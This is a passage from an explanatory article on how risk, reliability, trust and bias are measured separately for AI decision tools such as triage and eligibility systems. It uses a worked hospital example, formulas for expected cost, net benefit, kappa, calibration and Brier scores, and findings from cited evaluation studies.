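# Risk, reliability, trust and bias as separate measures of AI decision tools

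## What does each of the four measures describe?

An AI decision tool is an AI system whose output (a score, label, ranking or recommendation) informs a person's or organisation's decision. Hospitals use such tools to sort patients by urgency, government departments use them to screen applications, and employers use them to filter CVs. People who evaluate these tools usually report some mixture of risk, reliability, trust and bias, and risk, trust and bias appear together as performance measures in papers from 2020.

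The four words describe different things:

- Risk is the probability of harm from using the tool combined with the severity of that harm.
- Reliability is how steadily and predictably the tool performs as required across repeated runs, changed conditions and time.
- Bias is systematic error in one direction, including error that falls more heavily on one group than on another.
- Trust is a user's attitude or belief that the tool will help in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

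Reliability and bias are properties of the tool's outputs. Trust is a property of the people who use the tool, and risk depends on the tool, its users and the setting.

### Decision tools

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that replaces or assists human judgement at any point on the way to an administrative decision (one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests), even if an officer makes the final decision. It covers a program that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction and one that summarises a client's file for the officer who decides on eligibility, but not a spam filter or a check that the applicant filled in every field. The same test applies whether a system uses simple rules or a neural network.

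Clinical triage tools estimate how urgently a patient needs care. Many older ones are symptom checkers that take a patient through a fixed tree of questions. The newer ones combine vital signs, earlier health records and the free text of triage notes to estimate risk at or near arrival. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviews these newer tools.

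Eligibility tools decide, or help an official decide, who qualifies for something. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss Universal Credit, the British benefits system, whose software calculated a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window that began when they submitted their claim. Human Rights Watch reported that someone paid a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

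Language models that give advice are a more recent kind of decision tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one such model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The model generated recommendations while the clinician typed up the consultation, and the clinician was free to ignore them. Other models advise the public directly.

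### Accuracy and the two kinds of mistake

In an invented example, a hospital tool flags urgent cases among 1,000 patients. Group A has 600 patients and group B has 400, and 10% of each group are urgent. The tool flags 54 of the 60 urgent patients in A and 26 of the 40 in B. It wrongly flags 10% of the non-urgent patients.

| | Urgent patients found | Urgent patients missed | Others wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
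|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (600) | 54 of 60 | 6 | 54 of 540 | 90% | 10% | 90.0% |
| Group B (400) | 26 of 40 | 14 | 36 of 360 | 65% | 10% | 87.5% |
| All (1,000) | 80 of 100 | 20 | 90 of 900 | 80% | 10% | 89.0% |

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. Here the tool correctly flags 80 urgent patients and leaves 810 others alone, so it is right in 890 of 1,000 cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool finds. The false alarm rate is the share of non-cases that it flags.

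A tool that flagged nobody would be right about the 900 non-urgent patients, so its accuracy would be 90.0%, one point better, but it would find none of the urgent patients. When true cases are rare, accuracy mostly reflects performance on everybody else. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk (now under revision), lists false positive and false negative rates among the things a measure of accuracy should take into account.

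All of these figures presuppose a correct answer. The invented hospital example provides one, but real evaluations have to choose what counts as correct. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish symptom checker whose advice researchers compared with a nurse's assessment of the same 877 patients. The tool matched the nurse's category exactly in 53.7% of cases. The researchers also reported that 97.6% of its advice was "safe", which included over-cautious advice and some advice that was less cautious than the nurse's. Neither percentage is wrong, but a reader who sees only one of them will form a very different picture of the tool.

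### Four questions that 89.0% leaves open

Risk describes how much harm people can expect if the hospital uses this tool. The tool misses 20 urgent patients and raises 90 false alarms, for a total of 110 mistakes. Another tool could miss 90 urgent patients and raise 20 false alarms with the same accuracy of 89.0%, but hardly anyone would call the two equally dangerous. A missed patient may deteriorate in the waiting room, whereas a false alarm takes staff and space from other patients, which can also do harm in a crowded department. To estimate either tool's risk from these counts, somebody has to observe what happened to the patients afterwards and whether a nurse caught the mistake in time.

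Evaluations often don't measure what happens to patients. Alamoudi and colleagues found only four studies of AI triage in real primary care that met their criteria. All four tested rule-based tools and measured safety through technical proxies such as agreement and sensitivity. None followed patients over the long term or graded the severity of harm. Ashour and colleagues pooled four emergency department studies and got an AUC of 0.874, meaning the models would rank a patient who went on to need critical care or to deteriorate above one who did not about 87% of the time. They rightly conclude that this does not establish better outcomes for patients.

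The Kenyan trial assessed both the tool's advice and patients' outcomes. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had come with the tool's most severe alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result was also compatible with no effect. The trial therefore provided evidence that the advice was good, but did not establish that the tool reduced treatment failures.

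Measuring reliability requires running the tool more than once. The 89.0% figure comes from one pass over one set of patients. A second run on the same 1,000 records could also score 89.0%, whether its 110 mistakes fell on the same patients as before or on 110 entirely different ones. If they were all different, 220 patients would have received opposite answers in the two runs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of inconsistent advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. (The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models have since overtaken.) Where a tool gives probabilities instead of flags, evaluators also check its calibration,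 meaning whether events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time.

Bias describes the direction of a tool's mistakes and whom they affect. The hospital tool flags 170 patients when only 100 are urgent, so overall it flags too many. But its misses are mostly in group B, where it overlooks 35% of urgent patients, compared with 10% in group A. If the same 20 misses were split into 12 in A and 8 in B, sensitivity would be 80% in both groups and accuracy would still be 89.0%. Reporting accuracy by group helps only a little, because the many non-urgent patients dilute the 25-point gap in sensitivity to a difference between 90.0% and 87.5% in accuracy. None of the four primary care studies compared triage accuracy between social groups, although three had recorded patients' age and sex.

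The table cannot show how much the nurses trust the tool, because it has no data on what they believe. The same tool could produce the same counts in a ward where the staff believe every flag and in one where they stopped looking at the screen months ago. Measuring trust requires asking users what they believe, since watching what they do measures reliance, a related quantity. In Kenya the clinicians followed the reviewed advice fully in 19.5% of encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. These figures measure reliance and are only weak evidence about trust, because a clinician may set good advice aside when the queue is long.

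Some researchers conflate trust with trustworthiness, which means the qualities of a tool that would justify trust whether or not anyone trusts it. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found a "problematic conflation" of the two concepts. Some of the papers measured trustworthiness by users' ratings or users' agreement with the system, while others used technical scores such as precision.

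Risk also depends on the users, so it cannot be predicted from the model's accuracy alone. When Bean and colleagues gave their medical scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who worked through the same scenarios with the models' help did so in fewer than 34.5%, and a control group who used whatever they normally would at home did better. Some of the people using the models left out important symptoms, and some did not take up correct suggestions.

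### Random and systematic error

Mistakes also differ in whether they cancel out. Jacobs and Wallach explain this with a person's height. Each measurement with a ruler is the true height plus an error:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, they are random, and the average of many measurements approaches h. If a faulty ruler adds a fixed amount b each time, the error is systematic, and the average approaches h + b however many measurements one takes. Systematic error can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would make the average more precise but would not correct the overstatement.

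*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual convention in measurement theory, which links random error to reliability and systematic error to bias. Suppose some of the hospital tool's 14 misses in group B come from chance variation in its output. Running each record several times and taking the majority answer might catch some of those patients. It would not fix misses that arise because, say, the tool learned from records that described group B's symptoms poorly. A tool with no random error could still be biased, because it could miss the same 14 people on every run. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues similarly that when the people or models scoring an AI system all see the same distorted material, they can agree completely, but their agreement is no evidence that the score is right.

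### How to tell whether two measures are separate

Unlike height, which a ruler can measure at least roughly, trust and fairness cannot be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach call such qualities constructs. Researchers have to infer them from things they can observe, as they might infer socioeconomic status from income. Every such inference rests on assumptions that may not hold. For example, income is a poor guide to the status of an artist who earns little but has a large inheritance.

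Any measure of a construct can be checked for reliability and construct validity. A reliable measure gives the same result again when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, a change more plausibly due to the model than to the teacher. This check is of the measure's reliability, not the tool's, so an inconsistent questionnaire about a consistent tool would also fail it. Construct validity is the evidence that the numbers capture the construct and are useful for the purpose. It is a matter of degree, and the evidence takes several forms. Convergent validity, for instance, means that the measure agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct.

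The kind of validity most relevant to risk, reliability, trust and bias is discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure of one construct is not actually measuring another. Two measures should correlate only as much as the things they measure do, and those things can be related. For example, a measure of socioeconomic status in the United States should correlate somewhat with gender because of the wage gap, but a perfect correlation would mean the measure was faulty.

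In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used 53 models to test 56 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. They checked whether benchmarks with the same label rank the models alike, and whether benchmarks with different labels rank them differently. BBQ, which purports to measure bias, failed when scored by accuracy. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

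In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John out of prejudice or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't separate the two. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A general ability that helps on almost every test could raise correlations between benchmarks regardless of what they measure. The bias benchmarks also correlated weakly with one another, perhaps because "bias" covers several different things. If so, a weak correlation may reflect the breadth of the concept more than a bad test.

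Running the same check on decision tools would require measuring each of the four qualities independently in many tools or many hospitals. The invented hospital's counts show only that two tools can have exactly the same accuracy and differ in whom they miss, so accuracy does not determine bias. Finding out how often accuracy and bias diverge in practice would require data from tools in actual use.

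## How is the risk of using a decision tool measured?

Measuring the risk of using a decision tool requires estimating how often it will make each kind of mistake and how much harm each mistake will do. Evaluators can estimate the frequency by counting cases, but estimating the harm requires somebody to decide how much worse one outcome is than another. Two evaluators who agree on every count can therefore still disagree about whether a hospital should use the tool.

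### Probability and severity

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, divide a risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible scenario s has a probability p and a consequence x, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The invented hospital tool misses 20 of 100 urgent patients and wrongly flags 90 of 900 non-urgent patients, so its set has two members, misses and false alarms. Suppose for now that a miss does 50 units of harm and a false alarm does 1.

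| What goes wrong | Probability per patient | Harm | Probability of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly flags a patient | 9% | 1 | 11% |
| The tool misses an urgent patient | 2% | 50 | 2% |

Plotting the last column against the amount of harm gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They object to the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 units of harm and the certainty of 1 unit both come to 1. With several scenarios, multiplying each probability by its harm and adding the results gives the expected harm, which is the mean of the curve. Kaplan and Garrick think one number is not enough to describe a risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* nevertheless calls the expected value an "often-used definition". It is probably used often because two numbers are easier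 to compare than two curves.

Kaplan and Garrick also hold that risk depends on what the observer knows. They mention a man who would have seen no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he didn't know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Similarly, a hospital that had never split its results by group would put any patient's chance of being urgent and missed at 2%, while one that had would put it at 1% in group A and 3.5% in group B.

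Current law and guidance use much the same definition of risk. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change that definition. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) describes risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two parts.

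### Other meanings of "risk"

A risk score is a tool's estimate about a person, such as a 30% chance that a patient will deteriorate. It doesn't measure how dangerous the tool is to use, and a tool that gave every patient a low score could be very dangerous.

"High-risk" in the AI Act is a legal class that depends mainly on a system's purpose. The European Union lists emergency patient triage among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, so two triage tools with very different miss rates would normally fall into the same class. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but never one that profiles people. The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's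 *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026.

"Risk of bias" is a term from research appraisal. Reviewers use checklists such as PROBAST+AI, which covers studies of prediction models, to judge whether flaws in the choice of patients, the definition of outcomes or the analysis could have distorted a study's results. Because the judgement is about the study, a study with a low risk of bias may show convincingly that the tool it tested is biased or dangerous.

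### Expected cost

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to give each kind of mistake a cost and take the average:

expected cost per patient = (misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm) ÷ patients

Harm can be measured in any unit, and the harm of a miss is the extra harm compared with finding the patient. If a miss counts as 50 and a false alarm as 1, the hospital tool's average harm is (20 × 50 + 90 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 1.09 per patient. That figure means little without an alternative to compare it with. If the hospital had nurses review every patient urgently, it would miss nobody and raise 900 false alarms, an average harm of 0.90 per patient. The tool is therefore worse than flagging everyone.

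If a miss costs only 5, the tool costs 0.19 per patient and is much better than flagging everyone. Its error rates haven't changed.

| | Cost per patient if a miss costs 50 | Cost per patient if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tool (20 misses, 90 false alarms) | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| Use another tool with the same accuracy (90 misses, 20 false alarms) | 4.52 | 0.47 |
| Flag everyone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
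| Flag no one | 5.00 | 0.50 |

If a miss is as harmful as 40.5 false alarms, the tool's 20 misses and 90 false alarms do as much harm as the 900 false alarms from flagging everyone. If a miss is worse than that, flagging everyone is better than using the tool. If a miss is less harmful than 1.125 false alarms, flagging no one is better than using the tool, but so low a figure would be hard to defend for urgent patients.

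The tool's cost per patient differs greatly between the groups, which the overall cost doesn't show. If a miss counts as 50 and a false alarm as 1, the cost is 0.59 in group A (6 misses and 54 false alarms among 600 patients) and 1.84 in group B (14 misses and 36 false alarms among 400). The cost of flagging everyone for review is 0.90 in either group, so the tool is better than flagging everyone in A and about twice as bad in B. A hospital that used the tool only in A and flagged everyone in B would reduce the overall cost to 0.71, if the law and its own staff allowed it to treat the groups differently.

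These sums count the 900th false alarm as no more harmful than the first, but a department that marks every patient as urgent is no longer doing triage, and the patients who really are urgent may wait longer. They also make no allowance for anyone catching the tool's mistakes. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard, a source of danger, from the risk that remains once there are safeguards against it. Nurses are such a safeguard here. If they caught five of the 20 missed patients in time, the tool's figure would fall to 0.84 and it would be better than flagging everyone.

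### Who sets the costs

The people harmed by a mistake are often not the ones who decide how much weight it gets in a measure of risk. False alarms use up a hospital manager's staff time, but a miss harms the patient's health. A manager who thought mainly about staffing might give a miss a weight of 5, and a patient's family might think 50 too low.

NIST's framework leaves organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable, within any limits set by law and professional standards. NIST also notes that the people a system harms are not always its users. The AI Act is stricter about procedure but also gives no figure for acceptable risk, such as a maximum number of missed patients. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics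 and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, and so has to commit to a standard before seeing the results.

### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, gets at the costs indirectly. It asks how probable an urgent condition would have to be before a clinician would want to review the patient. This is the threshold probability, pₜ. A clinician who would review a patient with a 1 in 51 chance of being urgent, but not one with a lower chance, is in effect accepting 50 false alarms to find one urgent patient. The net benefit of a tool at that threshold is:

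net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of patients, true positives are the urgent patients the tool flags, and false positives are its false alarms. At a threshold of 1 in 51, the last fraction is 1/50. The hospital tool's net benefit is then 0.080 − 0.090 ÷ 50 = 0.0782, equivalent to finding 78.2 urgent patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Flagging everyone scores higher, at 0.100 − 0.900 ÷ 50 = 0.0820. At a threshold of 1 in 6, which treats a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, the tool scores 0.062 and flagging everyone scores −0.080. Flagging no one always scores zero.

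The ranking is the same as with expected cost, because the two formulas contain the same information. The advantage of the decision curve is that it plots net benefit over a whole range of thresholds, so nobody has to agree on one. The hospital tool is the best of the three options at any threshold between about 2.4% and 47%. Readers who consider 5% reasonable and readers who prefer 20% can both see that they should use it, and somebody who would review a patient at a 1% chance can see that they shouldn't. (This tool gives only a yes or a no, so its counts stay fixed. One that gave probabilities would flag different patients at each threshold, and the evaluator would have to count again each time.)

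Net benefit still gives every miss the same weight, so a missed broken wrist counts as much as a missed brain haemorrhage.

### Hazard analysis and severity classes

Hazard analysis starts from the ways a system can fail and works out the consequences of each. Engineers often use a form called failure mode and effects analysis, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts to AI. For each type of failure, the paper lists typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would prevent or limit it. For example, a tool may get worse because its users or the local policies have changed. Declining performance on a fixed set of test cases would be one sign, and the control would be to monitor for it and re-test.

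A team analysing the hospital tool would go through roughly these steps:

1. List the failures, such as missing a patient with chest pain, reading the wrong patient's record or going offline at night.
2. Give each failure a severity class and estimate its probability.
3. Ask whether a nurse would notice the failure in time.
4. Add controls, starting with the failures that are both severe and likely to go unnoticed.
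5. Estimate the risk that remains and decide whether to accept it.

Measuring the risk of using a tool can reveal dangers that error rates miss. Pan and colleagues describe an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single component appears to have failed.

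Severity classes give such a team a common vocabulary. A World Health Organization scale runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians used it to rate wrong next steps that the researchers used to test whether language models would repeat bad advice. "Severe" meant symptoms that required a life-saving or other major intervention, together with a shortened life or major lasting harm. The clinicians labelled 259 next steps and considered 13 harmless. The researchers collected two labels for some of the 259 to measure how much the raters agreed.

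No list of failures is complete. Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a category for everything the analysts haven't thought of and estimating its probability from experience, like that of any other category. They also note that the analysis of every alternative has the same gap, so the gap by itself can't be a reason to reject one option. For the hospital, the alternatives include carrying on without the tool.

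### Rare but severe harm

An average can look acceptable when most mistakes are trivial and a few are disastrous. Pan and colleagues offer a simple risk formula for AI agents, which act on their own as well as advising:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second term is the average severity of violations when they occur. But according to the same paper, severity is commonly heavy-tailed in such systems, so extreme cases are rare but account for a large part of the total harm. Tail measures describe those cases separately. One of them, conditional value at risk, is the average harm in a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%.

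Two more invented tools each miss 20 patients in 1,000, and each tool's misses do 1,000 units of harm in total, an average of 1.00 per patient. With the first tool, every miss does 50 units of harm. With the second, 19 misses do 10 each and one does 810. In the worst 1% of cases (ten patients), average harm is 50 with the first tool and 90 with the second. In the worst 0.1% (one patient), it is 50 and 810. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the size of the tail, which is another thing somebody has to choose.

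*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the harm language models do by leaving out clinical information, has a similar case. On its scale from 0 to 4, where higher scores mean more harm, Llama 4 averaged about 2.2 across nine scenarios about harm reduction and GPT-5.2 averaged about 1.8. But GPT-5.2's worst score was 4.0, while Llama 4 never scored above 3.0. Newer models have since replaced both. These scores are weak evidence of how harmful either model's worst responses can be, because 42 of the benchmark's 60 scenarios have only one response per model in the detailed results, and one bad answer can decide the maximum.

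The risk of rare, severe failures is usually hard to measure because there is little data on them. If a hospital uses a tool on 1,000 patients and none of them dies because of it, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the conditions where severe failures are most likely. This finds more failures, but the failure rate in these tests can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, evaluators would also have to know how often those conditions arise.

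### Grading AI errors by their clinical consequences

*When AI Gets it Wrong* (Alsayed, 2026) sorts errors in medication advice by the harm they could do to a patient. A missed drug interaction could cause a severe reaction, a false warning could lead to an unnecessary change of treatment, and a wrong dose could be toxic or ineffective. The paper reports three missed dangers, two wrong doses and one false warning.

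Alsayed did not test an AI system but wrote the scenarios and assigned the "AI outputs" to them, including the errors, so the frequencies reflect the author's choices. The text mentions ten scenarios, but the results list eight. The drugs have names like "Drug A", so readers cannot check how dangerous any of the combinations would be, and the paper has no numerical severity scale. It illustrates reasonably well why the type of error matters, but it provides no evidence about how often real tools make each type.

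*First, do NOHARM* (2025) is much stronger. Its benchmark has 1,100 items, made up of clinical consultation cases and ten variations of them. Experts rated the appropriateness of possible actions from 1 to 9, and a rating's distance from the midpoint determined how severe an error on that action would be. An automated grader checked which of these actions each model recommended. A severe harm counts as much as three moderate or 24 mild ones. The main score rewards models for both avoiding harmful actions and recommending appropriate ones, so a model can't score well just by recommending very little.

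*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes using a jury of language models for this kind of grading, summarises the benchmark's results for 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up sources. Their recommendations could cause severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so checking only for bad advice would have missed most of them. These results are judgements about written cases, and *First, do NOHARM* cautions that its harm rates are not rates of real clinical events, which would also depend on what the doctor and the patient did next.

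### Are severity weights too subjective?

A critic could reasonably say that this makes risk a matter of opinion, because nobody has observed that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a developer could choose whatever number favours its product.

Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, so using it doesn't avoid the choice of weights. With both weights set to 1, the hospital tool's expected loss is 0.11, which is one minus its accuracy of 89.0%. Few clinicians would choose equal weights. NIST advises that measurements of accuracy and reliability take into account that some failures cause more harm than others.

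Some of the disagreement is about facts, and evidence can reduce it. Following up missed patients would show how many deteriorated, and having two clinicians grade the same error would show whether they interpret the severity classes the same way. *First, do NOHARM* selected its weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, not because of evidence of this kind. That is a sensible way to stop small changes in the weights from altering the ranking, but it doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

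The remaining disagreement is about values, and it matters only if it changes the decision. If everyone rates the harm of a miss between 5 and 30, the hospital tool is better than flagging everyone, whichever figure they choose. If their estimates range from 5 to 50, they fall on both sides of the break-even point of 40.5, and more precise error rates will probably not settle which option is better. The hospital then has to choose a figure and defend it openly, preferably before it sees the results, because afterwards it could choose the figure to get either answer from the same counts.

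## What does it mean to call a decision tool reliable?

The hospital tool's expected harm of 1.09 per patient came from one pass over 1,000 records. A hospital that plans around that figure assumes the tool will keep making the same kinds of mistakes at the same rate. That is an assumption about reliability, but people use the word in at least four senses, and a tool can be reliable in one sense but not another.

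| A reliable tool... | Usual in | A tool can pass this and still... |
|---|---|---|
| gives the same result on repetition | psychometrics | be wrong about the same patients every time |
| performs as required, for a stated time and under stated conditions | engineering | fail as soon as the conditions change |
| gives probabilities that match observed frequencies | forecasting | give every patient the same probability |
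| is usually right | everyday speech | be wrong about different patients on each run |

In psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits such as intelligence, reliability means the consistency and precision of test scores (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025). Researchers usually estimate it in people by comparing scores on two versions of a test, or by checking whether the items in one test give consistent results.

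NIST takes the engineering sense of reliability from an international (ISO) standard, in which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure" over a given period in given conditions. But NIST also calls reliability a goal for the "overall correctness" of a system's operation, so its definition also covers accuracy. Everyday usage is broader still. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people whose most common worry about AI was unreliability, a category that covered hallucinations, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. Some studies define reliability as the rate of correct identification.

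The hospital tool could be reliable in the first and last senses, returning identical flags for identical records and classifying 89% of patients correctly. The same tool could also go offline every Sunday night and claim 95% certainty for flags that are right 47% of the time (80 of 170).

### Running the same case again

The simplest measure of consistency is test-retest agreement, the share of cases that get the same output twice. If two runs of the hospital tool were wrong about entirely different patients, 220 of the 1,000 patients would get opposite answers, so agreement would be 78%.

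Much of that agreement would arise by chance, because both runs leave most patients unflagged. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two runs flagged patients independently. Each run flags 17% of patients, so pₑ is 0.17² + 0.83² = 0.718, and kappa is 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The tool therefore looks much less steady by kappa than by its 78% observed agreement.

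Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between two different raters, which is separate from one rater's consistency across repeated runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used language models as judges to score other models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores on all three runs for 94% of items, but the weighted kappa between two judges was only 0.651. A hospital that sees a kappa value in a report has to check which comparison it refers to.

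Average agreement can hide a few very unstable cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges reversed about 14% of their verdicts when they repeated the same comparisons. Their verdicts never changed on many of the 29 questions, but were close to a coin flip on others.

Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency, which looks at success and failure instead of the output itself:

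outcome consistency = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four out of five succeed, and 0 if exactly half do. The hospital tool would score 0.78 if two runs made entirely different mistakes, but 1.00 if both made the same 110 mistakes, because a task that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent.

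The first version of the paper used a formula that gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome. The authors corrected it after four readers noticed the problem. The new formula still overstates reliability when a tool gets only a few runs. A task that the tool has a 50% chance of completing would score 0.2 on average over five runs, because some sets of five come out four to one or unanimous by chance. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

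Two related measures are pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k runs succeed. If a tool has an independent 80% chance of success on every run of every task, then over five runs it will succeed at least once on nearly all tasks, but every time on only about 33%. A tool that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 80% on both measures.

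None of these measures of repetition shows that the answers are right. The model in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) predicted people's ratings of an experience from what they had written about it. Across 11,020 sessions, pairs of runs gave exactly the same rating 87% of the time, but the predictions agreed with people's actual ratings only 67% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that language-model judges can give almost perfectly consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still change them when the order of the two answers is swapped.

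### Performing without failure

Running the same records through a tool twice in one afternoon gives little evidence of how it will perform months later. Engineers usually express reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure up to a given time. If the hospital tool misses 2% of all patients, the misses are independent, and the department sees 50 patients a night, the probability of a night without a miss is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

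Pan and colleagues argue that anyone calling a decision tool reliable must define failure, state the conditions the claim covers, and provide evidence from the exact configuration in question. They consider average benchmark accuracy a measure of capability rather than reliability.

The definition of failure can change the results considerably. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and count abstaining because the evidence is incomplete as a success. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems were right in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When the researchers also required an investigation free of prohibited shortcuts, these figures fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the systems' ranking changed.

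Evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts of a system retested whenever its model, prompt, tools or policy changes. So a test of the hospital tool in May might not apply to the version nurses are using in June, even if the name is the same.

A count of failures also has to be divided by the amount of use. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports of self-driving car disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) in California from December 2017 to November 2019.

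| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (compatible with no change) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (compatible with no change) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. The rate is still an imperfect measure of danger, because it leaves out hazardous driving in which nobody took over. For a triage tool, the equivalent of mileage would be the number of patients or hours of use, and Pan and colleagues complain that incident reports about AI rarely record such figures.

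Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition can apply directly to AI agents yet, because an agent may encounter almost any web page or instruction, and people haven't agreed on what counts as a failure. This is less of a problem for a triage tool that does one task in one department. The hospital can define failure and specify which patients the tool should cover, so it has little reason not to estimate a failure rate.

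### Probabilities that match frequencies

If a tool gives probabilities, evaluators can group its predictions into bins by stated probability and compare each bin with what happened. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

For each bin b, n_b is the number of cases, c̄_b is the average stated probability, and ȳ_b is the share of cases in which the event occurred. N is the total number of cases. The best score is zero, although overestimates and underestimates within a bin can cancel out.

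The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each stated probability c and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better here too. The hospital's 1,000 patients, 100 of them urgent, show how the two measures differ:

| Stated probability of being urgent | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for the 170 flagged patients, 0% for the rest | 0.110 | 0.110 |
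| 47% for the flagged patients, 2.4% for the rest | 0 | 0.062 |
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0.090 |

Changing the probabilities from the first row to the second corrects the calibration without moving any patients between the groups. The third row is perfectly calibrated and consistent, but it is useless for triage because it doesn't distinguish between patients. The Brier score penalises both miscalibration and this lack of discrimination, so the second row scores best. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

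### How unreliability limits validity

Classical test theory measures reliability as the share of the variation between cases that is not random noise:

ρ = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

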